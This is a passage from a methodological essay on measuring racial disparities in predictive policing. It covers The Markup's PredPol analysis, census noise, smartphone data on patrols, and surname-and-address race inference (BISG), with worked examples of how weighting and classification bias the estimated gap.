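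The reply fails entirely for forecasts of drug crimes, which usually have no victim to report them. Four departments used the software to make such forecasts, and Piscataway, New Jersey, alone received nearly 9,600. MacDonald said the company advises against predicting drug crimes but leaves the decision to its clients.

### Boxes smaller than census areas

A PredPol box covers just under six acres, about one city block. The block groups in the investigation contained an average of 28 blocks and 1,600 residents. Assigning a box to a block group therefore treats the box's residents as a random sample of the block group's residents.

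The invented city shows how much this can matter. Suppose South has two halves of 20,000 people each, with 18,000 Black residents in the western half and 10,000 in the eastern half. The ratio of Black to white exposure is 2.10 if 45 of South's 60 boxes are in the western half, and 1.29 if 45 are in the eastern half. An auditor who has figures only for South as a whole will get 1.65 in both cases.

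The Markup checked for this with block-level figures. These were available only from the 2010 census, so the reporters used only block groups whose Black, Latino and white populations had changed by no more than 20% since then. In 89 of the 135 that qualified (66%, against about half expected by chance), the block with the most forecasts had a larger Black or Latino share than the median block. The pattern was strongest in mostly white block groups, where it appeared in 36 of 46. In a mostly white block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. These results suggest that the main analysis understated the disparity. But the 135 make up only 2% of the block groups in the data, and neighbourhoods that change so little in eight years may not be typical.

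Some boxes cover no homes. Farmers Branch, Texas, was one of ten places that did not follow the general trend, and many of its boxes covered car parks, sports fields and businesses in wealthier white areas. In Piscataway, many were forecasts of drink-driving and traffic offences on major roads. The method counts these boxes towards the people who live nearby, although the drivers and shoppers may come from anywhere. In these cases it makes white residents look more exposed than they are. However, the reporters describe looking for this problem only in the places that did not follow the trend, and a car park in a Black neighbourhood would lead the method to overstate the exposure of Black residents.

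### Survey error

The American Community Survey reaches only a sample of households, so its estimates for a block group can have wide margins of error. The reporters ran the analysis with the low, central and high estimates for each group. The results barely changed for Black, Latino, Asian and white residents but changed a lot for Native Americans, whom the reporters then left out. When they published a percentage, they used the lowest of the three.

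Using the low end of a survey's margin of error is a careful way to support a claim such as "at least 51% of residents are Black", but it can distort a comparison between groups. If the survey puts an area's Black population at 100, give or take 90, and its white population at 1,000, give or take 250, the low estimates are 10 and 750. This cuts the Black count by 90% and the white count by 25%.

The effect seems to show up in The Markup's data sheet *Fresno, Calif*. Its figures for Asian, Black, Latino and white residents add up to only 73% of the city's population, with 65% in the most-targeted block groups and 75% in the least-targeted. Low estimates probably account for most of the missing people. The data sheet lists the Black share of the least-targeted block groups as 0.0%, which is more likely due to the margin of error than to a complete absence of Black residents. The investigation's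 overall counts of places are more reliable, since they held up under all three estimates.

### From areas to individuals

Even exact population figures would give only an average for each area. Suppose that officers following South's boxes stop 100 people. The method implies that 70 of them are Black, because 70% of South's residents are. Officers might have stopped 95 Black people and 5 white people, or 40 and 60, and the forecast map and the census would look the same in each case. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating a pattern across areas as if it must hold for the individuals in them. We can tell from the map and the census that the boxes fell mostly in Black neighbourhoods, but to conclude that they exposed Black people more than their white neighbours, we also need an assumption about what officers do once they arrive.

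The 5.9 million forecasts are recommendations for patrols, and nobody knows how many patrols followed. The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, the only one that gave the reporters substantial records of its responses, had logged visits to less than 2% of its forecasts. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Plainfield officials said that they had never used the system to direct patrols. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most forecast locations and more than an hour at some.

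### Noise in the 2020 census

The 2020 census gives auditors newer block-level figures than the reporters had, but the Census Bureau added random numbers to its counts to stop anyone from identifying people in the published tables. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and smaller areas added up to larger ones. The total population is exact for states but not for blocks.

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, measured the error in versions of the 2010 census that the Bureau had put through its new privacy process. The error in a block's total population averaged 4.9 people, and the typical error in its count of a racial group was about three. Half of all populated blocks have 23 people or fewer. If 8 of 23 residents are Black, an error of three in the published count changes the Black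 share from 35% to 22% or 48%. In a block group with 1,242 residents, the median, even an error of ten people changes the share by less than one percentage point.

Errors in different blocks partly cancel when an auditor adds many blocks together, but the same blocks are forecast repeatedly. One Fresno block with public housing received 5,758 forecasts, so an error in the estimate of that block's racial make-up would be counted 5,758 times.

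In 2010 the Bureau protected privacy by swapping the records of similar households between blocks. Kenny and colleagues found that this made racial counts about as inaccurate as the new method does. The Markup's recheck used those 2010 counts. Its blocks averaged about 60 residents, so an error of three people is about five percentage points. Random errors of that size would tend to pull the recheck's 66% towards 50%, so they can't explain the finding.

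The U.S. Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) advises combining blocks before using them. The Bureau's researchers found that figures for racial groups become reliable in block groups of about 450 to 499 people or more. Combining blocks reduces the noise but brings back areas much larger than the boxes. An auditor could calculate the ratio with both single and combined blocks and report how much it changes.

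The Bureau may stop adding this noise. A new order from the Trump administration bans it, and the Bureau may release less data as a result, Wang (2026) reported for NPR in June in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. If the Bureau stops publishing race for single blocks, auditors will have to use block groups again.

### Labelling areas by their majority

Some studies, such as the one by Semsar and colleagues on Baltimore, skip the weighting. They label each area Black or white according to who lives there and compare the two groups of areas. In the invented city, this method labels South as Black, with 1.5 patrol hours per 1,000 residents, and North as white, with 0.67. The ratio is 2.25, compared with 1.65 from weighting.

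The ratio rises because labeling the areas treats the 12,000 white residents of South as Black and the 6,000 Black residents of North as white. Each group's average then leaves out the members whose exposure differs most from the rest of the group. How much this exaggerates the gap depends on how mixed the areas are. Suppose two areas of equal size are 51% and 49% Black, and the first has 2.25 times as much patrol. The labels still give a ratio of 2.25, but the average Black resident has only 1.02 times the exposure of the average white resident.

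The ratio of 2.25 is correct as a comparison of neighbourhoods, which a city council might reasonably want when deciding how to divide patrols. But it would be an error to report that Black residents are 2.25 times as exposed as white residents.

### People who live there and people who are there

The census counts people where they live, but many patrols take place while they are at work, at school or shopping. Suppose that 20,000 of North's residents, with the same racial mix as North as a whole, spend the day in South. North then has 40,000 people present and 40 patrol hours, and South has 60,000 people present and 60 patrol hours. Both places get one patrol hour per 1,000 people, so Black and white people are equally exposed and the ratio of their exposure falls from 1.65 to 1.

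That result assumes that all patrols take place during the day. If a third of patrol hours fall at night, and everyone is at home then, the ratio over the full day is 1.19. PredPol's forecasts specify a shift, so an auditor with separate day and night population estimates could use the right one for each box.

Which count to use also depends on the harm being studied. To estimate the chance that an officer stops a passer-by, researchers should count the people present. If the concern is living with police constantly outside the door, there is good reason to keep counting residents, since commuters can go home.

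### Where officers actually went

A forecast map shows where software would send officers. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) measured where officers actually went in 21 of the largest US cities, using anonymised location data from phone apps between February and November 2017. The researchers looked for phones that appeared inside a police station on at least five days in a month and that moved from home to the station, around the city, back to the station and home again. They identified 9,833 patrol officers this way, then added up the hours the phones spent in each block group, excluding any moving faster than 50 miles an hour.

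No city confirmed which phones belonged to officers, so the researchers checked the method against other records. The number of officers they found in each city had a correlation of 0.98 with FBI figures for the size of its police force. In New York, the postcodes where the phones spent the night had a correlation of 0.71 with official figures on where officers live.

Officers spent about 3.6% more time in a neighbourhood for every 10 percentage points more Black residents it had, or about 5.3% more when comparing only neighbourhoods within the same city. By the within-city estimate, a neighbourhood like South, which is 70% Black, would get about 36% more police time than one like North, which is 10% Black. Adjusting for population, income, education, census response rates and homicides reduced the difference to about 22%. These factors therefore explain roughly a third of the extra time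 in neighbourhoods with more Black residents and all of the extra time in those with more Asian residents.

Chen and colleagues chose homicides because police records of them are more complete than those of other crimes. But homicides are rare, and an area can have many burglaries and no homicides. Some of the remaining 22% may reflect crime that the researchers did not measure, and they did not try to judge whether the allocation was good. The gap between the Blackest and whitest neighbourhoods also varied by city. Social and economic differences could explain almost all of Charlotte's very large gap, but not Austin's smaller one.

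As with PredPol, the average effect is clear but the overall relationship is weak. The racial make-up of neighbourhoods alone accounted for 1% of the variation in police hours across the 21 cities.

The study avoids the difference between forecasts and patrols, but its race data still come from the American Community Survey, which counts residents. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without weekday working hours, and for New York without tourist areas, and found much the same results. A reversal like the one in the invented city is possible, but it doesn't seem to explain the gap in these 21 cities.

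For six of the cities, the researchers could also match police hours to arrests. After the same adjustments, officers spending more time in Blacker neighbourhoods accounted for 57% of the extra arrests there, and more arrests per hour accounted for the other 43%. The 57% may slightly overstate the share due to patrol decisions, because making an arrest keeps an officer in the area.

The racial gap also changes over the course of a shift. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a research magazine from the business school where two of the researchers work, there was generally no racial skew in the first hour, and more officers went into Black neighbourhoods around the third hour. The gap may therefore not come from where commanders assign officers. If so, an auditor who checked only those assignments, or only a forecast handed out at roll call, could miss most of it.

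## Inferring a person's race from surname and address

Census figures describe the residents of a patrolled area, not the particular person an officer stops. If a police record includes that person's name and home address, an auditor can estimate their race more accurately, because many surnames are more common in one racial group than in others.

### Which police records identify people

Traffic citations, arrest reports and the files used for person-based forecasts normally include a name and a home address. Pasco County's deputies, for example, needed both to visit the people on their list.

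Place-based forecasts are harder to connect to named people, because patrol logs record where cars went. A log of 911 calls may include the caller's name, but the caller is rarely the person officers then question. When officers stop someone and let them go without a ticket, they often don't record a name.

Departments also tend to remove names before they publish data, so outside auditors usually need their cooperation. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) follows individual drivers through several stops, and only Arizona, Colorado and Texas had state patrol data that made this possible. (Names are also useful for checking the race that officers did record, as with Texas state troopers.)

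### Deriving the formula

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed for health data. Financial regulators have also used BISG to analyze car loans, and their analysis supported a case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

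Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$ belongs to racial group $r$:

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\, P(g \mid r, s)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\, P(g \mid r', s)}$$

The first factor, $P(r \mid s)$, is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, which the Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. The second, $P(g \mid r, s)$, is the share of group members with that surname who live in the area, which it does not publish. BISG replaces this with $P(g \mid r)$, the share of all group members who live there:

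$$P(r \mid s, g) \;\propto\; P(g \mid r) \times P(r \mid s)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Dividing each group's product by the total for all groups turns the products into probabilities that add up to 100%.

The replacement is correct if surname and location are independent given race, meaning that once we know someone's race, their surname doesn't help predict where they live. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, consider this reasonable for a white person called Smith but not for an Asian person called Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census category "Asian" combines Indian, Chinese, Vietnamese and other groups, which have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

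Suppose that 40% of the people in a region with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One census tract, Hillside, has 1% of the region's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents. For a person with the surname who lives there, multiplying the surname percentage by the tract percentage gives 40% × 1% = 0.4% for Black and 60% × 0.1% = 0.06% for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.06) = 87%.

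Another tract, Lakeside, has 0.05% of the region's Black residents and 0.2% of its white residents. Multiplying these shares by the surname probabilities gives 0.02 and 0.12, so the probability that a Lakeside resident with the same surname is Black is 0.02 / 0.14 = 14%.

### Residents and people whom police stop

Census percentages describe residents, but an auditor of police stops needs the racial mix of the people stopped, which is different if officers stop one group more often. Kallus and colleagues state the formal requirement that, for any given name and place, the probability of each race must be the same in the audited records as in the census.

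If police stop Lakeside's Black residents at twice the rate of its white residents, the 0.02 for Black residents becomes 0.04. The probability that a stopped person with the surname is Black is then 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%, but BISG still gives 14%.

In a hypothetical group of 700 people from similar tracts, 100 are Black and 600 are white, and BISG gives each person a 14% probability of being Black. Police stop 20 of the Black people and 60 of the white people. An auditor who applies 14% to each of the 80 stops will count about 11 Black people instead of 20 and find the same stop rate for both groups. The method undercounts Black people among those stopped when officers stop them at a higher rate than white people with the same BISG probability.

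| Black stop rate relative to white | True probability, Hillside | True probability, Lakeside |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (BISG is correct) | 87% | 14% |
| Twice as high | 93% | 25% |
| Four times as high | 96% | 40% |

The error is largest for people whose race is hardest to infer from name and address. When the Black stop rate is twice the white rate, the error peaks at 17 percentage points, for people to whom BISG gives a 41% chance of being Black.

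The flaw does not affect every kind of disparity. Suppose a forecast sends more officers to Hillside, and they stop Black and white residents at the same rate. The people they stop then have the same racial mix as Hillside's residents, so 87% remains correct. BISG is therefore better suited to auditing where a forecast sends officers than whom they stop there.

McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to adjust the formula to the racial mix of the population under study, if they know it. An auditor who knew that police stopped Black residents twice as often could make that correction, but the audit is supposed to find that number.

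Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, propose a solution that requires some records with known race. Their method adds those records to a scaled-down version of the census count. For example, the region might have 200,000 Black and 600,000 white residents, and Lakeside 100 and 1,200. Black people are 25% of the region but 40% of the people with the surname, so the surname is twice as common among Black people as among white people. Ordinary BISG compares 100 × 2 with 1,200, which again gives a 14% probability that a Lakeside resident with the surname is Black.

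Now suppose the auditor knows the race of 70 people from Lakeside whom police stopped, 10 Black and 60 white. Scaling the census counts down to 1% and adding the stops gives 11 Black and 72 white, and a probability of 22 / 94 = 23%, close to the true 25%. At full weight, the census counts would give only 15%, because the 1,300 residents far outnumber the 70 stops.

The method improved estimates of disparity in home loans and voter data. Using it on police records would require the stops with known race to be typical of those without it. The race recorded for a stop would also usually be the officer's perception.

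### First names, rare surnames and zero counts

The most common extension of BISG, known as BIFSG, adds a factor for first names. If a Lakeside resident with the surname has a first name that is five times as common among Black people as among white people, the odds that the resident is Black rise from 1:6 to 5:6, and the probability from 14% to 45%. BIFSG also requires first names to be independent of surnames and addresses given race.

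The Census Bureau first published a racial breakdown of first names in April 2026. The file covers 53,616 names, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026).

The surname file includes only names that at least 100 people had in the 2020 census, which leaves out about 10% of the population. For people with unlisted surnames, BISG normally uses the racial mix of their area instead. In North Carolina and Florida, 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters have unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters.

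Dasanaike and Imai fill this gap with a language model that turns each name into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar names get similar lists. A second program learns which lists go with which race. They trained their best version on the full names of two million voters in four Southern states and tested it in a fifth, North Carolina. Among voters there with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a tract's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Among all voters, the error fell only from 4.5 to 4.0 points, because most have a listed surname.

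Census counts of zero cause a different error. If the census shows no Asian residents on a block, the formula multiplies by zero, and an Asian family there gets a 0% probability of being Asian whatever its surname. In *Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (2022), Imai, Olivella and Rosenman proposed treating the counts as uncertain measurements, so that a zero becomes a small positive number.

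The size of the problem can be seen in BISG's concordance, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher probability of belonging to that group than a randomly chosen non-member. A concordance of 50% is no better than guessing. Imai (2022) reports in *Supplementary Materials for Addressing census data problems in race imputation* that BISG's concordance for Asian people was 91% on blocks without the zero-count problem but 82% overall.

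Greengard and Gelman's *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) found that BISG's statewide racial totals were also often inaccurate, and that its county totals were frequently worse. Their version adjusts the probabilities until they add up to known totals, but an auditor rarely has such totals for police stops.

More complex machine-learning methods have not reliably done better. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared methods on 267,212 pandemic loans to US businesses whose owners had stated their race. The comparison used the businesses' ZIP codes because the public file had no home addresses.

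A machine-learning model trained on voter files did about as well as BISG for most groups but noticeably worse for Asian people. Another model, designed to classify nationalities worldwide, estimated that 83% of the owners were white and 3% were Black, when the true figures were 56% and 24%. Surnames alone identified Hispanic and Asian owners better than BISG, which also uses location, so adding location does not always improve accuracy.

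All the methods that estimate individuals' race overcounted white owners and undercounted Black ones. The same selection flaw that affects police stops may partly explain this. Black people were 24% of these borrowers but only 12% of the US population, so census figures would understate the chance that a borrower was Black.

### Accuracy by group

Six Southern states ask people for their race when they register to vote, so researchers can check inferred race against self-reported race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses the voter files of all six states, with more than 38 million voters. The table shows how often the most probable race, based on first name, surname and census block, matched the voter's own answer.

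| Self-reported race | Correct, men | Correct, women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% |
| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% |

Other studies report figures that sound better. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordances of 0.93 for white and Black people, 0.94 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and 0.95 for Hispanic people. These are compatible with the table because a Black voter with a 40% probability of being Black ranks above most white voters, which raises the concordance, even though the voter's most probable race is still white.

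An overall error rate is even less informative. *STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voters, but that figure depends heavily on white voters, who are the largest group and the easiest to classify.

Voter files also leave out non-citizens and people who have never registered, some of whom police stop. Inferences of race may be less accurate for these people, since the surnames missing from the census file are disproportionately common in immigrant communities.

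### Marriage, mixed ancestry and integrated neighbourhoods

Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname, so BISG may infer the husband's race instead of the wife's. In Dasanaike's data, 13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women shared the surname of a partner of another race. Excluding these women cut the difference in accuracy between Asian men and women from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

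North Carolina's old voter files allowed a direct test because they show the surnames women had before changing them. Dasanaike looked at women who had changed their surname and were living with a man of another race who shared the new one. The new surname gave the right race for only 11% of the Hispanic women and 14% of the Asian women. The previous surname gave the right race for 51% of the Hispanic women and 40% of the Asian women.

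An auditor whose police records include middle names could recover some maiden names. In North Carolina and Louisiana, 42% of women who share their partner's surname have a surname as their middle name, but in Florida only 15% do. Surname changes at marriage also matter less in records that are mostly about men. *Risk of Police-Involved Death by Race/Ethnicity and Place, United States, 2012–2018* (Edwards, Esposito and Lee, 2018) reports that police encounters led to the deaths of 8,581 men and 889 women between 2012 and early 2018.

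Mixed ancestry is harder to infer. A surname usually comes from the father, so the surname of someone with a Korean mother and a white father called Miller gives no hint of Korean ancestry. Few surnames or neighbourhoods distinguish people who report two or more races as a group, either. In Imai's figures, the concordance for the "Other" category is 59%, barely better than guessing.

*The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a finding that datasets from 24 states and Puerto Rico misclassified more than 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native. Those datasets used several methods, so not all of the errors came from BISG.

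BISG identifies Black people mainly by their address, because many of their surnames are also common among white people. It therefore works best where segregation is strongest. In an integrated or mostly white area such as Lakeside, it gives every Black resident with the example surname a 14% probability of being Black, and an auditor who picks the most probable race will count them all as white.

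Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that these errors were strongly correlated with demographic and socioeconomic factors. Among voters with unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai found the largest errors for Black and Hispanic people in the wealthiest tracts and for white people in the poorest. So an audit that relies on BISG is most likely to miss Black drivers who live in affluent, mostly white suburbs.

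### Tests on police and court records

Few tests have used police records, and the clearest one covers deaths rather than stops. Edwards and colleagues studied 6,295 men killed by police, using a database that volunteers and researchers compile from news reports and public records. The database gave no race for 470 of the men, so Edwards and colleagues estimated it from surname, age, gender and location.

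They first tried the method on the men whose race the database did give, and set the cut-off so that it would wrongly assign a man to a group only 5% of the time. It identified 91% of Latino men, 65% of Asian men, 57% of Black men and 50% of white men. When they applied it to the 470, a third remained unclassified. The researchers deliberately chose a strict cut-off. A looser one would have found more Black men but also made more mistakes.

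In a follow-up, *Risk of being killed by police use of force*, Edwards, Lee and Esposito (2019) instead estimated missing race by combining surname probabilities with the victim's age and sex, the cause of death and the racial make-up of the county. They carried the uncertainty through to their final estimates. Leaving out the 9% of cases without a recorded race would have made the risk of being killed look lower than it was. The Raza Database Project similarly used the census surname list to look for Latinos recorded as white, other or unknown in national databases of police killings.

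In the closest court test, *Inferring Race and Ethnicity Demographics from U.S. Census Data*, Hamilton (2022) used Tennessee's list of potential jurors, which comes from more than six million driving licence and state identity card records with self-reported race. Hamilton inferred race from ZIP codes alone and compared the results by county.

The method estimated Black shares well. Its estimates of Hispanic shares tended to be too low in counties where Hispanic people were more than 3% of the list (a median of 4.5% against a true 5.0%) and too high in the others (1.9% against 1.4%). The inferred figures usually made the jury list look more representative than it was. However, ZIP codes are much larger than tracts, so these results are a weak guide to how BISG would perform on the same list.

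### Photographs

Some police records include a photograph, such as a mugshot or a driving licence picture. The database of police killings classifies many victims from published photographs, so its race data are partly perceived race. The 2018 test therefore compared BISG partly with other people's judgement, rather than with how the men would have described themselves. The database also allows only one category per person, so it probably undercounts Black Latinos.

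A third party's judgement of race from a photograph can be useful for auditing officers' decisions, because it may be closer to what the officer perceived than a census category is. Pierson and colleagues suggested that police departments take a random sample of stopped drivers and compare the race each officer recorded with a third party's judgement of the licence photograph. Mugshots would not work for this, because police take them only of people they have arrested.

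## How errors in inferred race change the estimated gap

BISG gives each person in a record a probability for each race. Two common methods turn these probabilities into a single figure, such as how much more often police stop Black people than white people. Threshold classification assigns a person to one race when the probability passes a cut-off, such as 80%. Probability weighting splits the person across races, so someone with a 90% chance of being Black and a 10% chance of being white adds 0.9 to the Black total and 0.1 to the white total. Both methods can misestimate the gap even when every probability is correct.

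### Two neighbourhoods and two kinds of policing

Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. Eastside is 90% Black and Westside is 10% Black, and everyone else is white. The auditor knows where each person lives but not their race, so the auditor assigns each Eastside resident a 90% probability of being Black and each Westside resident a 10% probability.

In case one, officers stop 10% of Black people and 5% of white people in both neighbourhoods. In case two, they ignore race but stop 10% of everyone in Eastside and 5% of everyone in Westside.

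| | Case one: stops depend on race | Case two: stops depend on place |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in Eastside and Westside | 95 and 55 | 100 and 50 |
| True gap between Black and white stop rates | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Threshold classification | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Probability weighting | 3.2 points | 4.0 points |

Threshold classification treats everyone in Eastside as Black and everyone in Westside as white, so in case one it estimates stop rates of 9.5% for Black residents and 5.5% for white residents. Weighting assigns 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91 of the stops to the town's 1,000 Black residents and the other 59 to its 1,000 white residents, which gives rates of 9.1% and 5.9%.

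In case one, weighting goes wrong as it did in the Lakeside example, counting only 5.5 Black people among the 55 stopped in Westside when there are 10. In case two, the people stopped have the same racial mix as their neighbourhood, so weighting gives exactly the right answer.

Weighting therefore captures the effect of where police patrol but understates the effect of whom they choose to stop there, which is the part people are most likely to suspect of racial bias. Most stop records reflect both effects. The underestimate grows as neighbourhoods become more mixed. If Eastside were 70% Black and Westside 30%, weighting would capture only 0.8 of the 5 points in case one.

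### The condition for weighting to be correct

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the size of the error. For group $g$, as the number of records grows, the difference between the weighted rate $\hat{\mu}_g$ and the true rate $\mu_g$ approaches

$$\hat{\mu}_g - \mu_g \;\to\; -\frac{E\left[\mathrm{Cov}(A_g, Y \mid Z)\right]}{P(A_g = 1)}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if police stop the person and 0 otherwise, $A_g$ is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the set of proxies, such as surname and address. The covariance is positive if police stop group members more often than other people with the same proxies. In case one the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.0045 in both neighbourhoods. Half the town is Black, so the error is −0.0045 / 0.5 = −0.009, and the estimated Black rate is 9.1% instead of the true 10%. The estimated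 white rate is too high by the same amount.

Weighting is therefore correct if the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same proxies. If this condition fails, the formula gives the error that remains with unlimited data, so collecting more records doesn't remove it.

The condition holds whenever a program makes the decision and the proxies include everything the program uses. PredPol's formula gives the same forecast to everyone in a square, so an auditor who knows the racial mix of each square can weight by it without this error. Chicago's list does not meet the condition, because its scores depended on arrests and age. If police arrested Black men more often than white men with the same surname on the same block, weighting would understate the gap in scores.

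McCartan and colleagues show that the weighted gap is always too small if Black people have the higher rate at every combination of surname and place. An auditor who is confident that this condition holds can report the weighted gap as a minimum. Otherwise, weighting can overstate the gap. If officers stopped 20% of Eastside's white residents, 10% of its Black residents and 5% of everyone in Westside, the true gap would be 3.0 points and weighting would give 4.8.

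### Why threshold classification errs in both directions

Threshold classification counts Eastside's 100 white residents as Black and Westside's 100 Black residents as white. In case one, police stop these mislabelled people at the rate for their own race, which differs from their neighbours' rate. Counting them in the wrong groups brings the two averages closer together and shrinks the estimated gap from 5.0 points to 4.0.

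In case two, the mislabelled people have the same stop rate as their neighbours. The method leaves the 100 Black people in Westside, whom police seldom stop, out of the Black average, and the white residents of heavily policed Eastside out of the white average. This widens the gap from its true value of 4.0 points to an estimated 5.0.

The two errors can also cancel. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of being stopped, plus 3 percentage points for living in Eastside and another 3 for being Black. The true gap is 5.4 points, and threshold classification also gives 5.4, but the auditor could not tell that the estimate was right only by luck.

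A high cut-off also leaves people in mixed areas unclassified. Suppose the town in case two has a third neighbourhood of 1,000 people, half of them Black, where police stop 7.5% of everyone. The true gap across the town falls to 2.7 points, which weighting estimates correctly. Threshold classification with an 80% cut-off drops the whole neighbourhood and still gives 5.0.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had stated their race. They inferred race from the racial mix of each applicant's census tract. Threshold classification overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them.

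The overstatement shrank as the researchers lowered the cut-off from 90% to 50%. They warn that this is not a reason to prefer a low cut-off, because the improvement came from two errors offsetting each other. The cut-off also affected who was in the data, because 63% of applicants had no assigned race at 90%, compared with 6.5% at 50%.

### Inferred race in insurance audits

Insurance regulators now face the same problem. Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and a New York circular letter both allow the use of inferred race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines what happens when an auditor uses inferred race instead of actual race.

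One study matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. Every premium assumed a clean driving record and a 2017 Honda Accord, so premiums could differ between races only through ZIP code, age and gender. This is close to case two, with premiums in place of stops.

Based on voters' stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Assigning each voter the most probable race given their name and ZIP code raised the estimated gap to $3.42, which is 29% too high. In the second case, threshold classification overestimated the gap by 25%.

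They also calculated that if every voter paid exactly the average premium for their race, as in case one, the wrong labels would have made the estimated gap too low, at $1.71. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but they marked 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black.

In the real data, label errors depended on where people lived. The method tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, and areas with larger Black populations had higher premiums. This more than offset the shrinkage in the estimated gap.

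Auditors often adjust for other differences between groups to isolate discrimination. Adjusting for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap to $1.74 with stated race and $2.27 with inferred race. The inferred figure was still about 30% too high, so the adjustment did not correct for the errors in the labels. Xin and colleagues conclude that inferred race can be a diagnostic tool but not a definitive measure of discrimination. Weighting would probably have done better here, because most of the gap came from ZIP code, which is one of the proxies.

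### Bounds on the gap

Instead of choosing between the two methods, an auditor can report every gap that is consistent with the data. Kallus and colleagues treat the problem as one of two tables that nobody can join. One shows who was stopped and where they live, and the other shows the racial mix of each place. If police stop $S$ of the $N$ residents of a place, and $B$ of the residents are Black, the number of Black people among those stopped must satisfy

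$$\max(0,\; S + B - N) \;\le\; \text{Black people stopped} \;\le\; \min(S,\; B)$$

In case one, police stop 95 people in Eastside, which has 900 Black and 100 white residents, and 55 people in Westside. The people stopped in each neighborhood could all be Black or all be white. If all 150 are Black, police stop 15% of the town's Black residents and no white residents, and the rates are reversed if all 150 are white. The data therefore allow any gap from −15 to +15 points. Case two has the same range because it also has 150 stops.

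Kallus and colleagues prove that limits of this kind cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. The range shrinks to a single value only if, in each place, the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome, but better proxies do narrow it. If Eastside were 98% Black and Westside 2%, the range in case one would be 0.8 to 8.8 points, enough to show that police stop Black people more often.

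Few American neighbourhoods are that segregated, and stops are usually rare enough that everyone stopped in a place could belong to its smaller racial group. Bounds on the gap in police stops will therefore often be too wide to show even which group police stop more. Kallus and colleagues found wide bounds for mortgage lending, where the proxies for race were location and income, and much narrower bounds for doses of a blood thinner, where genetic data predicted race well.

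They argue that a wide range is still a useful warning against drawing conclusions from poor data. This is fair, but the range from −15 to +15 includes some absurd possibilities. At −15, police would be stopping 95 of Eastside's 100 white residents and none of its 900 Black residents. Ruling out such cases requires an assumption about how police behave, and the other remedies differ mainly in which assumption they make.

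### Bracketing the gap in US tax audits

The closest example from law enforcement is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which selects people for audit partly by algorithm. Its records contain names and addresses but not race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the racial gap in audits in two ways and showed when the true gap must lie between the two estimates.

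The gap can be estimated by probability weighting or from the slope of a line relating people's outcomes to their probability of being Black. In case one, the stop rate rises from 5.5% to 9.5% as that probability rises from 10% to 90%. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives a gap of 4.0 / 0.8 = 5.0 percentage points, which is correct. In case two, the slope gives 6.3 points, which is too high.

The slope is correct if, within each race, the outcome is unrelated to the probability of being Black. It is too high if police stop people in mostly Black areas more often than people of the same race elsewhere. The weighted estimate is too low if police stop Black people more often than white people with the same probability of being Black. If both are true, the real gap lies between the two estimates. The range is 3.2 to 5.0 points in case one and 4.0 to 6.3 in case two, and the true gap is at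 one end of each range.

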